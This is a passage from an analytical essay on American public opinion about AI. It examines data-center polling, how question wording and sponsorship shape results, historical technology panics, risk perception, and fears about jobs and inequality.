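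Another way to check how firm opinions are is to ask the same people twice. Annenberg did this about four months apart, and the correlation between first and second answers was 0.55 for opinions of local data centers and 0.64 for opinions of AI's impact on the country. Opinions of data centers were therefore somewhat less stable, though part of the instability must come from people who really changed their minds. Even for how often people use AI, which is closer to a plain fact, the correlation was only 0.66, so 0.55 hardly suggests that people were answering at random.

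An opinion formed on the spot can be reasonable. Someone who has never heard of data centers can still decide, on being told that one is a large building full of computers, that she would rather have a park. But poll figures based on such opinions change when the pollster describes the building differently. In Global Strategy Group's survey, opponents of a local data center outnumbered supporters by nine points. When the pollsters specified that it would run on clean energy instead of fossil fuels, supporters led by 31 points.

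Both ITIF and Gallup found more opposition to data centers than to power plants, so a general dislike of construction can't account for the results. ITIF asked about ten kinds of project and found that 46% of respondents opposed a data center, 33% a power plant or other electric infrastructure, and 23% a warehouse. Gallup used parallel wording for two projects and found that 71% opposed an AI data center and 53% a nuclear plant. Gallup's figure for data centers is 25 points higher than ITIF's, but the order is the same in both polls, which is a good reason to trust comparisons within a poll more than the level of any one figure.

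Pew found that people who had heard more about data centers were more negative about their effects. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. On quality of life nearby, the figures were 51% and 35%. In Gioino (2026), *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*, Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centers, blames "a lack of education" for the opposition. If ignorance were the main cause, we would expect people who had heard more to be less opposed.

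People who have heard a lot about data centers don't necessarily know a lot about them, and people who already dislike them may pay more attention to the news. CBS News found that people who felt they knew less were less likely to favor a local data center, and concluded that unfamiliarity adds to their unease. This finding and Pew's can both be true, because people who know little are more likely to say "not sure", which makes them less likely either to favor data centers or to condemn them. The industry might gain something by explaining itself better, but Pew's figures give it little reason to expect that publicity alone will win people over.

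### Who pays for the poll

Sponsors can often get the figures they want by choosing the question. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for rules on AI, commissioned a poll of registered voters in July. ARI (2026) reports that 57% preferred "clear rules" on data centers, including protection against higher bills, and 23% preferred a moratorium on all new ones. Two months earlier, Milltown had found 49% in favor of a moratorium and 16% against. Opinion was hardly becoming friendlier to data centers in between, but the questions were different. Milltown asked whether people supported a moratorium, while ARI made them choose between a moratorium and something that sounds more moderate.

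In its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), ARI also asked voters to choose among three statements. The statement that data centers bring benefits but need stronger rules was chosen by 42%, while 29% chose the one urging communities to limit construction and 14% the one urging them to support it. The most popular statement was close to ARI's own position. It was also the only one that people who were torn or didn't know what to think could comfortably choose.

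Other sponsors have their own interests:

- Milltown Partners advises leading AI labs and technology startups. Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* (2026) offers readers the messages "most likely to move public opinion".
- ITIF wants data centers built. Its president, Daniel Castro, calls them "essential infrastructure" and says that America can't succeed in AI if its people oppose them.
- The AI Policy Institute, which commissions frequent polls on AI, wants the government to regulate the technology more strictly.
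- Climate Power wants data centers to run on wind and solar power, and its pollsters' memo recommends arguments for persuading voters of this.

A stake in the result is a reason to read a poll's question closely, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. ITIF wants more data centers, but it published a poll in which they came last out of ten kinds of development. That finding is awkward for ITIF, though it could also help it raise the alarm. Public First found even less opposition when it polled for POLITICO, which has no obvious stake, so ITIF's sponsorship is probably not why its figure is so much lower than Gallup's. Milltown is harder to judge because its clients might like to hear that opposition is mild, but it also sells advice on a backlash and so has a reason to find one.

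### What to check before trusting a figure

Readers of a poll most need to see the full question, its answer options and whatever came just before it in the survey. If a pollster won't show these, it is safer not to rely heavily on the figure. ITIF's press release and Axios' article on Milltown both give results without the exact question, and Milltown asks readers to fill in a form before they can download its report.

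Poll figures also depend on who was asked. In January, Pew asked only people who had heard of data centers about their effects, and 50% of that group said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 185*, 2026). That was 38% of all adults. By August, the share of all adults had risen to 50%, according to Brian Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026). Comparing the two 50% figures directly would hide this rise.

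Comparing polls from the same sponsor can mislead in the same way if the question has changed. Early in 2026, a poll for Climate Power asked about building data centers in areas where people live. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* reports that 52% were opposed altogether and 16% supported building near communities, including their own. In the April survey, 44% opposed a data center in their community and 35% supported one. Pollsters who kept their wording fixed found that attitudes became less favorable during the spring, so the difference between the two polls should not be read as growing support.

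Two press releases may describe the same poll. America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, published findings on how much people have heard about data centers and whom they trust to handle them. These figures all match those in Global Strategy Group's memo for Climate Power, so the survey is almost certainly the same. The respondents were voters, as the memo says, but the coalition calls them "Americans".

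## Whether worry about AI is part of a general unease about new technology

Some writers see worry about AI as a stand-in for a wider anxiety about technology itself. The Federalist argues that Americans distrust AI because the last twenty years of technology have disappointed them. In its account, enthusiasts said the internet and social media would bring people together, but people ended up lonelier and hooked on apps, so they expect AI to make things worse. The magazine also describes a fear of rapid change that nobody can control.

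Those explanations lead to different predictions. People who fear uncontrolled change should be wary of gene editing and self-driving cars as well as chatbots. But a mother who distrusts AI because she thinks social media harmed her daughter is drawing on her experience of one industry's products. She may have no worries about a new vaccine, so her distrust is hard to describe as a general unease about technology.

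The usual argument that worry about AI is part of a general unease about new technology is based on history. New machines have repeatedly alarmed people for at least two centuries, so alarm may simply be how people react to them, and AI is the latest example.

### Two centuries of worry about machines and jobs

The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816, are the best-known example. Their name has become a word for anyone who hates technology, but Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth find in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015) that the Luddites' motives varied from place to place. In Nottingham, where the riots began, workers cared more about low wages and working practices than about mechanization. In Lancashire, machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. In Yorkshire, the wool-croppers,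 who finished woven cloth, did want to slow mechanization. The farm laborers of the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32 attacked threshing machines, but they were just as angry about cheap migrant labor from Ireland.

Machine-breaking can therefore fairly be described as a proxy for other grievances in Lancashire, where it expressed discontent with pay and employers, but not in Yorkshire, where the croppers objected to machines that did their work. The attacks looked much the same in both counties. None of these cases looks like a general dislike of new technology.

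Economists of the time argued over the "machinery question", whether machines made workers as a class worse off. David Ricardo, a leading economist, had believed that machinery was good for everyone, but announced in 1821 that he had changed his mind. He assumed that employers pay wages out of a fund of capital. If a manufacturer spends £1,000 of that fund on building a machine, £1,000 less is left for wages, and some workers may lose their jobs before higher profits rebuild the fund. Ricardo thought this would happen only in restricted circumstances, and that machinery would raise the demand for labor in the long run. He was rich and had no job to lose, so it is hard to attribute his worry to insecurity.

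Machines did not cause mass unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, and most economists had lost interest in the question by the late nineteenth century. But factories quickly ruined the handloom weavers and frame knitters, whose incomes fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues cite an estimate that real wages in England grew by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect productivity gains.

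The worry returned in the 1930s. Ewan Clague, a labor economist who later ran the US government's employment statistics, predicted in 1935 that machines would keep displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. He added that age and death would eventually reduce the surplus of older workers. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment at the time had little to do with machines. Lonigan was closer to the truth, since the jobs came back once wartime spending revived demand.

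In 1964 a group of academics and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost everything with very little human labor. A federal commission on automation reported two years later that weak demand had caused most of the unemployment. By then the unemployment rate was below 4%.

Mokyr and colleagues note that worries about technology have often appeared when economic growth was slowing. People who are out of work, or fear losing their jobs, may look for a cause and settle on the most visible one. The 1964 warning fits this pattern less well, because the economy had been recovering for three years by then. Even where the pattern holds, a link between bad times and fear of machines is evidence that economic insecurity feeds the fear, and gives little support to the idea that people are uneasy about new technology as such.

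### Radio, comic books and smartphones

Parents have repeatedly worried about their children's use of new media. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. The number of radios in the country had grown from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. Later generations of adults worried in similar terms about comic books, television, video games and social media.

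Orben, a psychologist, thinks these panics repeat because several groups keep them going. The public worries about a new technology, especially its effect on children. Politicians take up the cause, which wins them good headlines with little effort, and leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, since they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. By the time they have useful evidence, people are worrying about something newer.

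In the 1950s many Americans blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and legislators restricted what the comics could contain. Teenage aggression continued, and critics later blamed other things, such as video games. Orben suggests that blaming a new medium allowed politicians to avoid causes that were harder to deal with.

This helps explain how alarm spreads, but it is weak evidence for the second link. The parents who worried about radio in 1935 were not the ones who worried about smartphones in 2015, so the cycle could go on for centuries without anyone having a lasting unease about technology. Orben also writes mainly about children and their leisure. Americans do worry about what AI will do to children, but they also worry about hacking and jobs, and a third of them see a high risk of extinction, a fear that was not part of the alarm over comic books.

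Another weakness of histories of technological fear is that they select technologies that caused alarm and leave out those that didn't. Americans celebrated the polio vaccine in 1955 and adopted washing machines with little protest. To show that new technology generally frightens people, a historian would have to list all the major inventions of a period and count how many caused alarm.

### Why a recurring fear can still be right

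The record of past fears about new technology is less reassuring than it seems. People often cite it to suggest that worry about AI will look silly in fifty years, and some of that worry may.

Some people who feared new technology were right. A handloom weaver who said in 1815 that machines would ruin weavers correctly predicted his own future, regardless of how his grandchildren fared.

A panic can also end without anyone showing that it was mistaken. Orben finds that research never settled the worries about radio or television, and that attention shifted to the next technology. According to the University of Cambridge, a later report in *Science* by Orben and another researcher argues that the science is too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account. Orben therefore thinks the cycle may let real harms go unaddressed.

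People who fear a technology can also help prevent the harm they fear. The British Parliament published graphic evidence on child labor and factory accidents in 1837 and tightened the laws on factory work over the following decades. Critics of the factories deserve some of the credit if conditions turned out better than they expected.

The most important difficulty with treating worry about AI as part of a general unease about technology is that AI may replace mental work, which earlier machines could not. Mokyr and colleagues point out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or reason, which left people plenty to do. Writing seven years before ChatGPT, they found it "frighteningly plausible" that AI and robots would make this time different for large parts of the labor market. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's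 *Technological Progress Anxiety* makes the same point about machines that replace human brains, and compares human workers to horses.

Mokyr and colleagues still thought permanent mass unemployment very unlikely, because of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better than people at everything, it makes economic sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the remaining tasks to people. But comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have something useful to do, and the pay could be very low. In 1930, horses were still relatively good at some tasks, but most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. We can't tell from what happened to the weavers whether the same will happen to people.

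Where a fear comes from also doesn't determine whether it is justified. Someone who fears AI only because she distrusts every new machine might be right that it is dangerous, and years of studying nothing but AI might still leave someone else wrong about it.

### The trouble with calling people technophobes

The geographer Thomas Dekeyser objects to the idea of one general fear of technology. *Techno-negative* (Dekeyser, 2026) traces a long history of people who refused machines, and an extract titled *“Technophobe!” A Short History of An Insult* covers what others called them. Dekeyser credits the word "technophobe" to the journalist Henry Hazlitt, who used it in 1946 against unions that were trying to protect jobs from automation. Dekeyser argues that the insult reduces anger, disgust, sadness and even boredom to a single irrational fear, which lets people dismiss critics without answering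 their reasons.

One of Dekeyser's examples is Tolstoy Farm, a community that Mohandas Gandhi founded in South Africa. Gandhi required its members to do manual work because he thought it wrong for a few people to labor while the rest lived off them. This is a moral argument, and one can reject it without assuming that Gandhi feared machinery. Another example is MOVE, a Philadelphia group that rejected electricity and processed food. Newspapers had attributed the group's way of life to fear of progress for years before the city's police bombed its house in 1985, killing 11 people.

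Computer Weekly's *AI interview* with Dekeyser describes the people who resisted technology, and their motives, as widely varied. Other historians see more continuity. Fox's *Against the Machine*, reviewed in American Scientist, places the Luddites, the Romantic poets and the back-to-the-land movement in a single tradition of resistance lasting two hundred years. ICCT, a research center on terrorism, finds three recurring worries: that technology will destroy people's livelihoods, cut them off from one another and from nature, or end human life altogether.

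Americans mention versions of all three worries when pollsters ask about AI. But the same worries could recur because people in different periods want the same things, such as an income and companionship, and machines sometimes threaten those things. This explanation does not require a separate anxiety about technology itself.

Dekeyser is sympathetic to the refusers, who are an unusual group. A person who tells Pew that she is more concerned than excited about AI is probably not one of them, and may well use a chatbot at work. Still, Dekeyser's complaint is fair when applied to the displaced-emotion version of the proxy claim.

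### Dread, unfamiliarity and nuclear power

Psychologists have asked why some hazards frighten people far more than others. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues had several groups, including students, members of the League of Women Voters and professional risk experts, rate how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The participants also rated each one on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it.

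Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people who call a hazard uncontrollable usually call it catastrophic too. Slovic's summary of this work, *Perception of risk* (1987), reduced the qualities to two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is the degree to which a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and forced on people. Unfamiliarity is the degree to which it seems new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Dread influenced whether people wanted strict regulation more than unfamiliarity did.

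Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of nearly every scale. The League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Both expose people to radiation, but patients agree to X-rays and doctors supervise them, and an X-ray machine can't make a large area uninhabitable, as a nuclear accident can.

The experts seem to have thought mostly about deaths in an average year. The League members also considered how bad the worst year might be, which is reasonable if accidents are rare but enormous.

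Americans who turned against nuclear power were objecting to that technology in particular, not to new technology in general. Nuclear power was deeply unpopular with much of the public after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, but in the same years Americans were buying microwave ovens and home computers by the million. If a general unease about technology had caused the opposition, they should have turned against other new technologies at about the same time.

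Other surveys suggest roughly where AI falls on Slovic's two dimensions. It probably scores high on dread, since many Americans fear losing control to it and many use it without having chosen to. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements about what AI might do over the next ten years. Respondents saw the most risk in criminals misusing AI, AI supervising private life and AI determining warfare, and the least in AI being humorous. The three highest-rated risks all involve a loss of control, and AI determining warfare could also be catastrophic.

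Unfamiliarity is harder to judge. Many Americans now use chatbots, so AI is familiar to them as an everyday tool. But much of their worry is about systems that don't exist yet, and they learn little about those from using a chatbot to write emails. If this is right, growing use should make AI less strange without making it much less dreaded, which would help explain why use has grown so much since 2023 while concern has stayed high.

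### How one feeling can shape every answer

Slovic and several colleagues also studied what they called the affect heuristic. People often judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from a quick overall feeling about it. If they dislike it, they rate its risks high and its benefits low.

People usually rate a technology's benefits as lower when they rate its risks as higher, although in the world risk and benefit ought to go together, if anything. People put up with dangerous technologies such as cars mostly because they are useful, and a technology that was both dangerous and useless would not last long. In an experiment that Slovic and three colleagues published in 2000, people who read that nuclear power had large benefits then rated its risks lower, although the text gave them no information about its risks. When the researchers gave people less time to answer, the inverse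 relationship between their ratings of risk and benefit became stronger.

Brauner and colleagues found the same pattern for AI. Each respondent rated 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, and the researchers averaged each person's answers. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64, so people who thought AI riskier tended to think it less useful. When the researchers compared statements instead of people, the correlation was −0.52.

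These numbers could come from beliefs about AI as well as from feelings. Someone who believes that AI makes a lot of mistakes has good reason to think an AI doctor would be both dangerous and of little use. She would give the same answers as someone who just dislikes the idea, so researchers can't tell the two apart from a correlation.

The affect heuristic shows how a general unease about technology could influence many specific answers. Someone who is uncomfortable with new technology might rate AI badly on jobs, privacy and medicine without having thought much about any of them. But a dislike of AI in particular would have the same effect. To tell which is responsible, researchers have to measure attitudes to technology separately from attitudes to AI.

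### Does a general attitude to technology predict worry about AI?

Brauner and colleagues gave respondents a standard set of questions on technology readiness, meaning how willing and able a person is to use new technologies. They also measured AI readiness, which covers understanding AI and feeling able to use it.

| Characteristic of the respondent | Correlation with perceived risk of AI | Correlation with perceived benefit of AI |
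| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology readiness | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| AI readiness | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Age | 0.20 | −0.18 |

People who are comfortable with new technology tend to see less risk and more benefit in AI, but the relation is weak. Comfort with technology shares about 2% of its variation with perceived risk and 5% with perceived benefit (the squared correlations). Neither respondents' trust in other people nor their willingness to take risks was clearly related to their views of AI, which is some evidence against the idea that worry about AI comes from an anxious or distrustful personality.

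Errors of measurement could be hiding a stronger relation. The technology scale was reliable, with a score of 0.88 out of 1, but the AI averages were probably less so, because each person happened to rate a different 15 statements. If their reliability was as low as 0.5, the corrected correlation with perceived risk would be

0.15 ÷ √(0.88 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23,

ignoring the minus sign. The correlation with perceived benefit would rise to about 0.35. Technology readiness would then account for about 5% of the variation in perceived risk and 12% of that in perceived benefit, which is still a long way from "mainly".

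A better objection is that technology readiness is the wrong measure. It shows whether people get on with new devices, while the second link is about whether they think technological change is going badly. A software engineer can be excellent with devices and still believe the technology is ruining society.

American research that measures general unease about technology more directly finds a stronger connection. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes a study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues that measured "techno-skepticism" with statements such as "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies". Techno-skepticism strongly predicted whether people supported the use of AI.

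This is the best evidence for the second link in its technological form, but it has two problems. First, another of the statements was that new technologies are more about making profits than about improving lives, and people who agree with that may object to the companies that sell technology rather than to technology itself. Second, AI is so widely discussed that a respondent who reads the words "new technologies" partway through a survey on AI is likely to think of AI, so the researchers may partly have measured the same attitude twice.

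Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, using an opt-in panel matched to the census. They found that concern about AI varied with people's trust in science, which they measured by asking whether science can solve almost any problem or tends to replace old problems with new ones. Concern also varied with whether people preferred unrestricted innovation or the precautionary principle, the rule that one should not go ahead with something new until reasonably sure it is safe.

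These are general attitudes, so the result gives the second link some support. But the precautionary principle is an opinion about policy, and people can hold it without being anxious. Some may also have adopted it because of their view of AI, rather than the other way round. A voter who had never thought about regulating inventions might decide, after two years of reading about chatbots, that companies should prove their products safe before releasing them.

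The General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972, has asked people whether science makes our way of life change too fast. The share who agree measures how common the feeling is, but not whether those who agree worry more about AI than others do.

General unease about technology also doesn't easily explain when concern about AI rose. Nearly all of the rise that Pew recorded came within eight months, and a deep unease could hardly have grown that fast. It could still have affected who became worried, if people who were already uneasy reacted most strongly to the news about ChatGPT, but something specific to AI must have triggered their worry.

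### Welcome in medicine, unwelcome elsewhere

People's views of AI depend heavily on what it is used for. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies and other sources, more than half from 2023 or 2024. Support tends to be higher where AI adds to what people can do, as in medical diagnosis, and lower where it replaces human judgment or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. Similarly, medical research is almost the only area where Americans expect AI to do more good than harm.

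Germans rated medical diagnosis as the most useful possible application of AI. They rated AI improving health as the most positive of all 71 statements, at +24% on a scale where zero is neutral. AI supervising private life and AI deciding about people's deaths each scored −51%. Experience with AI doesn't remove such distinctions. Palm and colleagues cite research by Horowitz and others in which people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons.

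The averages don't show that people judge each use of AI on its merits, unaffected by general unease about technology. Suppose half the population is uneasy about technology and rates medical AI at +10 and AI surveillance at −70, while the other half rates them at +50 and −30. The averages are +30 and −50, the same as if nobody was uneasy about technology and everyone gave those two ratings.

The averages do rule out unease so strong that it overrides everything else. In the example, the purpose of the AI changes a person's rating by 80 points, while unease changes it by only 40. To find out whether there is any general unease, researchers have to check whether the same people are unusually negative about every use of AI, and then whether they are also negative about technologies unrelated to AI.

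Medicine may also be a special case. Nearly everyone wants cures for diseases, and a person who dislikes new technology can want them badly enough to make an exception. But wanting cures doesn't always mean accepting AI in medical care, since most Americans are uncomfortable with AI handling tasks like diagnosis and treatment.

### The young should be the least worried

If worry about AI came from a general discomfort with new technology, we would expect older people to worry most. In the German survey, older respondents were less comfortable with new technology and saw more risk in AI. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study why adults keep believing that new influences corrupt the young. They look for an answer in adults' own experience of technology, with the idea that people see technologies they didn't grow up with as dangerous. They separate this idea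 from the question of whether any particular technology does harm.

American adults under 30 no longer fit this pattern. They use AI a great deal, yet they have gone from the least concerned group to one of the most negative. Not even these adults grew up with AI, since a 25-year-old in 2026 was already about 21 when ChatGPT came out. But because no older adult grew up with it either, this can't explain why the young changed their minds more than anyone else.

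The Federalist's argument about the digital revolution is a better explanation of young adults' distrust of AI. They have spent their whole lives with the internet and much of their youth on social media, so their distrust could come from knowing the technology industry too well. The magazine cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies in which 61% of men aged 18 to 29 said they often feel they have little control over what happens to them. This doesn't show that those men blame technology, or that they worry more about AI than other men their age. A survey could test the argument by asking young adults whether social media has been good for them and comparing their answers with their views of AI.

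The timing also fits this explanation poorly. By late 2022, young Americans had lived with smartphones and social media for more than a decade, yet relatively few of them were more concerned than excited about AI. Disappointment with the internet may have made them readier to think badly of AI, but most of that disappointment already existed in 2022. Something else must have changed for them since then, and the obvious candidate is their job prospects.

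## Jobs, inequality and distrust of the people in charge

Young adults' worry about finding work is much more specific than unease about new technology, and it suggests a different explanation of why people dislike AI. On this view, people object to who controls AI, who gains from it and who loses. They might welcome the same technology if they expected a share of the proceeds or trusted the people in charge.

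This explanation combines three mechanisms, and each predicts something different. If people fear for their own income, worry should be greatest among those whose work AI can do and those who could not manage without a paycheck. Retired people with good pensions should be fairly calm.

If people worry about AI because they think it is unfair, their own prospects should have less effect on how worried they are. A surgeon who feels safe can still be angry that a few shareholders will get rich while office workers lose their jobs. Her worry should depend on how she expects the gains to be divided, and a believable plan to share them should reduce it.

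If people distrust the companies and officials in charge of AI, they would probably worry even about uses that don't threaten jobs, such as surveillance. They would probably worry less about the same system if someone they trusted ran it.

Fear of losing work to AI supports the second link only if the insecurity comes from something other than AI. In the Associated Press report *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, can picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. His worry is about his livelihood, but it is also plainly about AI.

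### Jobs in general and one's own job

In June 2026, 71% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI will lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found that 79% expected fewer jobs. Young adults' expectations have worsened especially fast. Among those under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points in two years in Pew's surveys and by 13 points in one year in Gallup's.

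Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for Gallup that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In a separate Gallup study, *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis (2026) found that about 19% thought their job was somewhat or very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology. In most waves, only 3% or 4% chose "very likely".

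Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 41% of employed adults at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The figures don't conflict, because people can worry about something they think unlikely, and losing a few hours is less serious than losing a job.

*Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (Henson, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of Texas voters, whose answers changed as the questions moved closer to their own lives.

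| Expected effect of AI on | Positive | Negative | No impact or no opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The economy | 29% | 49% | 22% |
| Their career prospects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Their "current work or job" | 23% | 21% | 56% |

Texans were pessimistic about the economy but evenly divided about their present job. Among those who expected any effect on their job, slightly more thought it would be good than bad. Some of the 56% in the bottom row must be retired or out of work.

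Most people could be right to predict both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten of those who expected to keep theirs.

Fear for one's own job is also too rare to explain most of the public's unease. More than half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI. About six in ten adults have a job, so Saad's 27% of workers is about 16% of adults, and the Annenberg figure comes to about a quarter. Some of the other concerned adults may fear for a relative's job, though. London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption* reports that half of Americans feared that AI could cost them or someone in their household a job.

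The Texas poll gives some reason to doubt that poor job prospects turned young adults against AI. Voters under 30 were the age group most optimistic about AI's effect on their career prospects, with 41% expecting it to help and 29% expecting it to hurt. They are a small group in a single state. But people can expect fewer jobs in the country, as three-quarters of young Americans do, without expecting to be out of work themselves.

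### What AI has done to employment so far

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young workers, rather than because they dismissed more. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

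The three economists don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same trouble in government survey data. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with previous summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

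Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a restaurant counts as employed but doesn't appear on a software company's payroll. Results from France are similarly mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, while total employment at firms that use AI heavily is much the same as at other firms.

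Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. Jeffrey Dixon's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Fortune, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 employed adults. About 3% had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 6% had landed a job that AI created and 9% had received a promotion linked to it. The survey leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and still hasn't found another, so 3% is probably too low. In Gallup data reported in Revell's *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (2026), only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main reason. But workers don't always know why they were laid off, and layoff counts leave out people who were never hired.

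So the fear only partly follows what has happened to jobs. Young adults have become more worried as hiring of people their age has weakened in occupations exposed to AI. But Gallup also found that the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expect fewer jobs rose from 75% to 84% in a year, although experienced workers have hardly been affected. They are presumably reacting more to what they read, or to what they have seen AI do, than to layoffs among people like themselves. They could still be right, because the pollsters asked about the next ten or twenty years, and employment in 2026 can't show what will happen over that time.

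### Who people think will gain

Very few workers think workers will benefit most from AI. *AI at Work* (2026), by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reports on a survey of 1,533 people in the workforce that Ipsos conducted for the group in June. When asked about widespread use of AI at work, 51% said the benefits would go only or mostly to owners and executives, and 6% said mostly or entirely to workers. One in seven thought nobody would benefit.

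The same survey helps to separate concern about unfairness from fear for one's own income. Two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse, by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people, and this share was similar at all levels of income and education. But 46% of workers with a college degree thought AI would improve their own job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. We would expect this pattern if people judged AI's effect on workers in general by its fairness rather than by their own prospects.

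ABC News likewise found that inequality worries people at all income levels about equally. But a sense of unfairness can't fully explain the dislike of AI either. In that poll, 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society but only 36% saw a high risk of greater inequality, so at least 11% of Republicans dislike AI for some other reason.

Some questions may also make concern about unfairness look more widespread than it is. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found that 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Hardly any economic change benefits everyone, so people who are optimistic about AI's economic effects could have given the same answer.

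Open-ended questions avoid this problem because people choose their own words. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, jobs and economic displacement were by far the most common theme, but only about one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs, automation or wealth going to the owners of AI.

### Trust in companies and in government

In Gallup's 2026 survey, 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and 41% of them had no trust at all. Republicans were the most trusting political group, at 35%.

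The distrust may go well beyond AI. Blue Rose Research's polling for a climate campaign, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), found that 64% of Americans think the country is "rigged for the elite". Only 26% preferred the other statement, that things are mostly fair and people who work hard can get ahead. Neither answer suited people who think the system is somewhat unfair but not hopeless. Blue Rose used online panels and was looking for messages that would help candidates for governor.

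Blue Rose concludes that this low trust is "supercharging" fears about who will benefit from AI. That may be true, but its presentation reports the two opinions separately and doesn't show that the same people hold both. A comparison of voters suggests the connection is fairly weak. Among Kamala Harris's voters, 88% called the country rigged, compared with 41% of Donald Trump's. Yet Harris voters were only somewhat more pessimistic about AI's effect on American jobs. The share expecting a good effect minus the share expecting a bad one was −53 points among Harris voters and −45 among Trump voters.

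Party differences are larger on how fast AI should develop and how serious its risks are, and that fits the idea better. Harris and Trump voters differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only a rough check.

A general dislike of large technology companies doesn't fit the results well either. Blue Rose found that 78% of respondents had a favorable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon, and both companies develop AI. OpenAI was slightly unpopular, with 29% favorable and 36% unfavorable, and 79% hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to say. But people can like a company's products without trusting it with power. When Blue Rose asked whom people trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centers, "Big Tech companies" came last, well behind oil and gas companies.

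People also want more from the government than they expect it to deliver. In the winter Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults call it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many want the government to protect workers. But in a January 2026 Fox News poll, only 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

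Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll in late 2025, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry's narrow lead would be odd if distrust of AI companies were the main reason people worry.

### What predicts worry when other things are held constant

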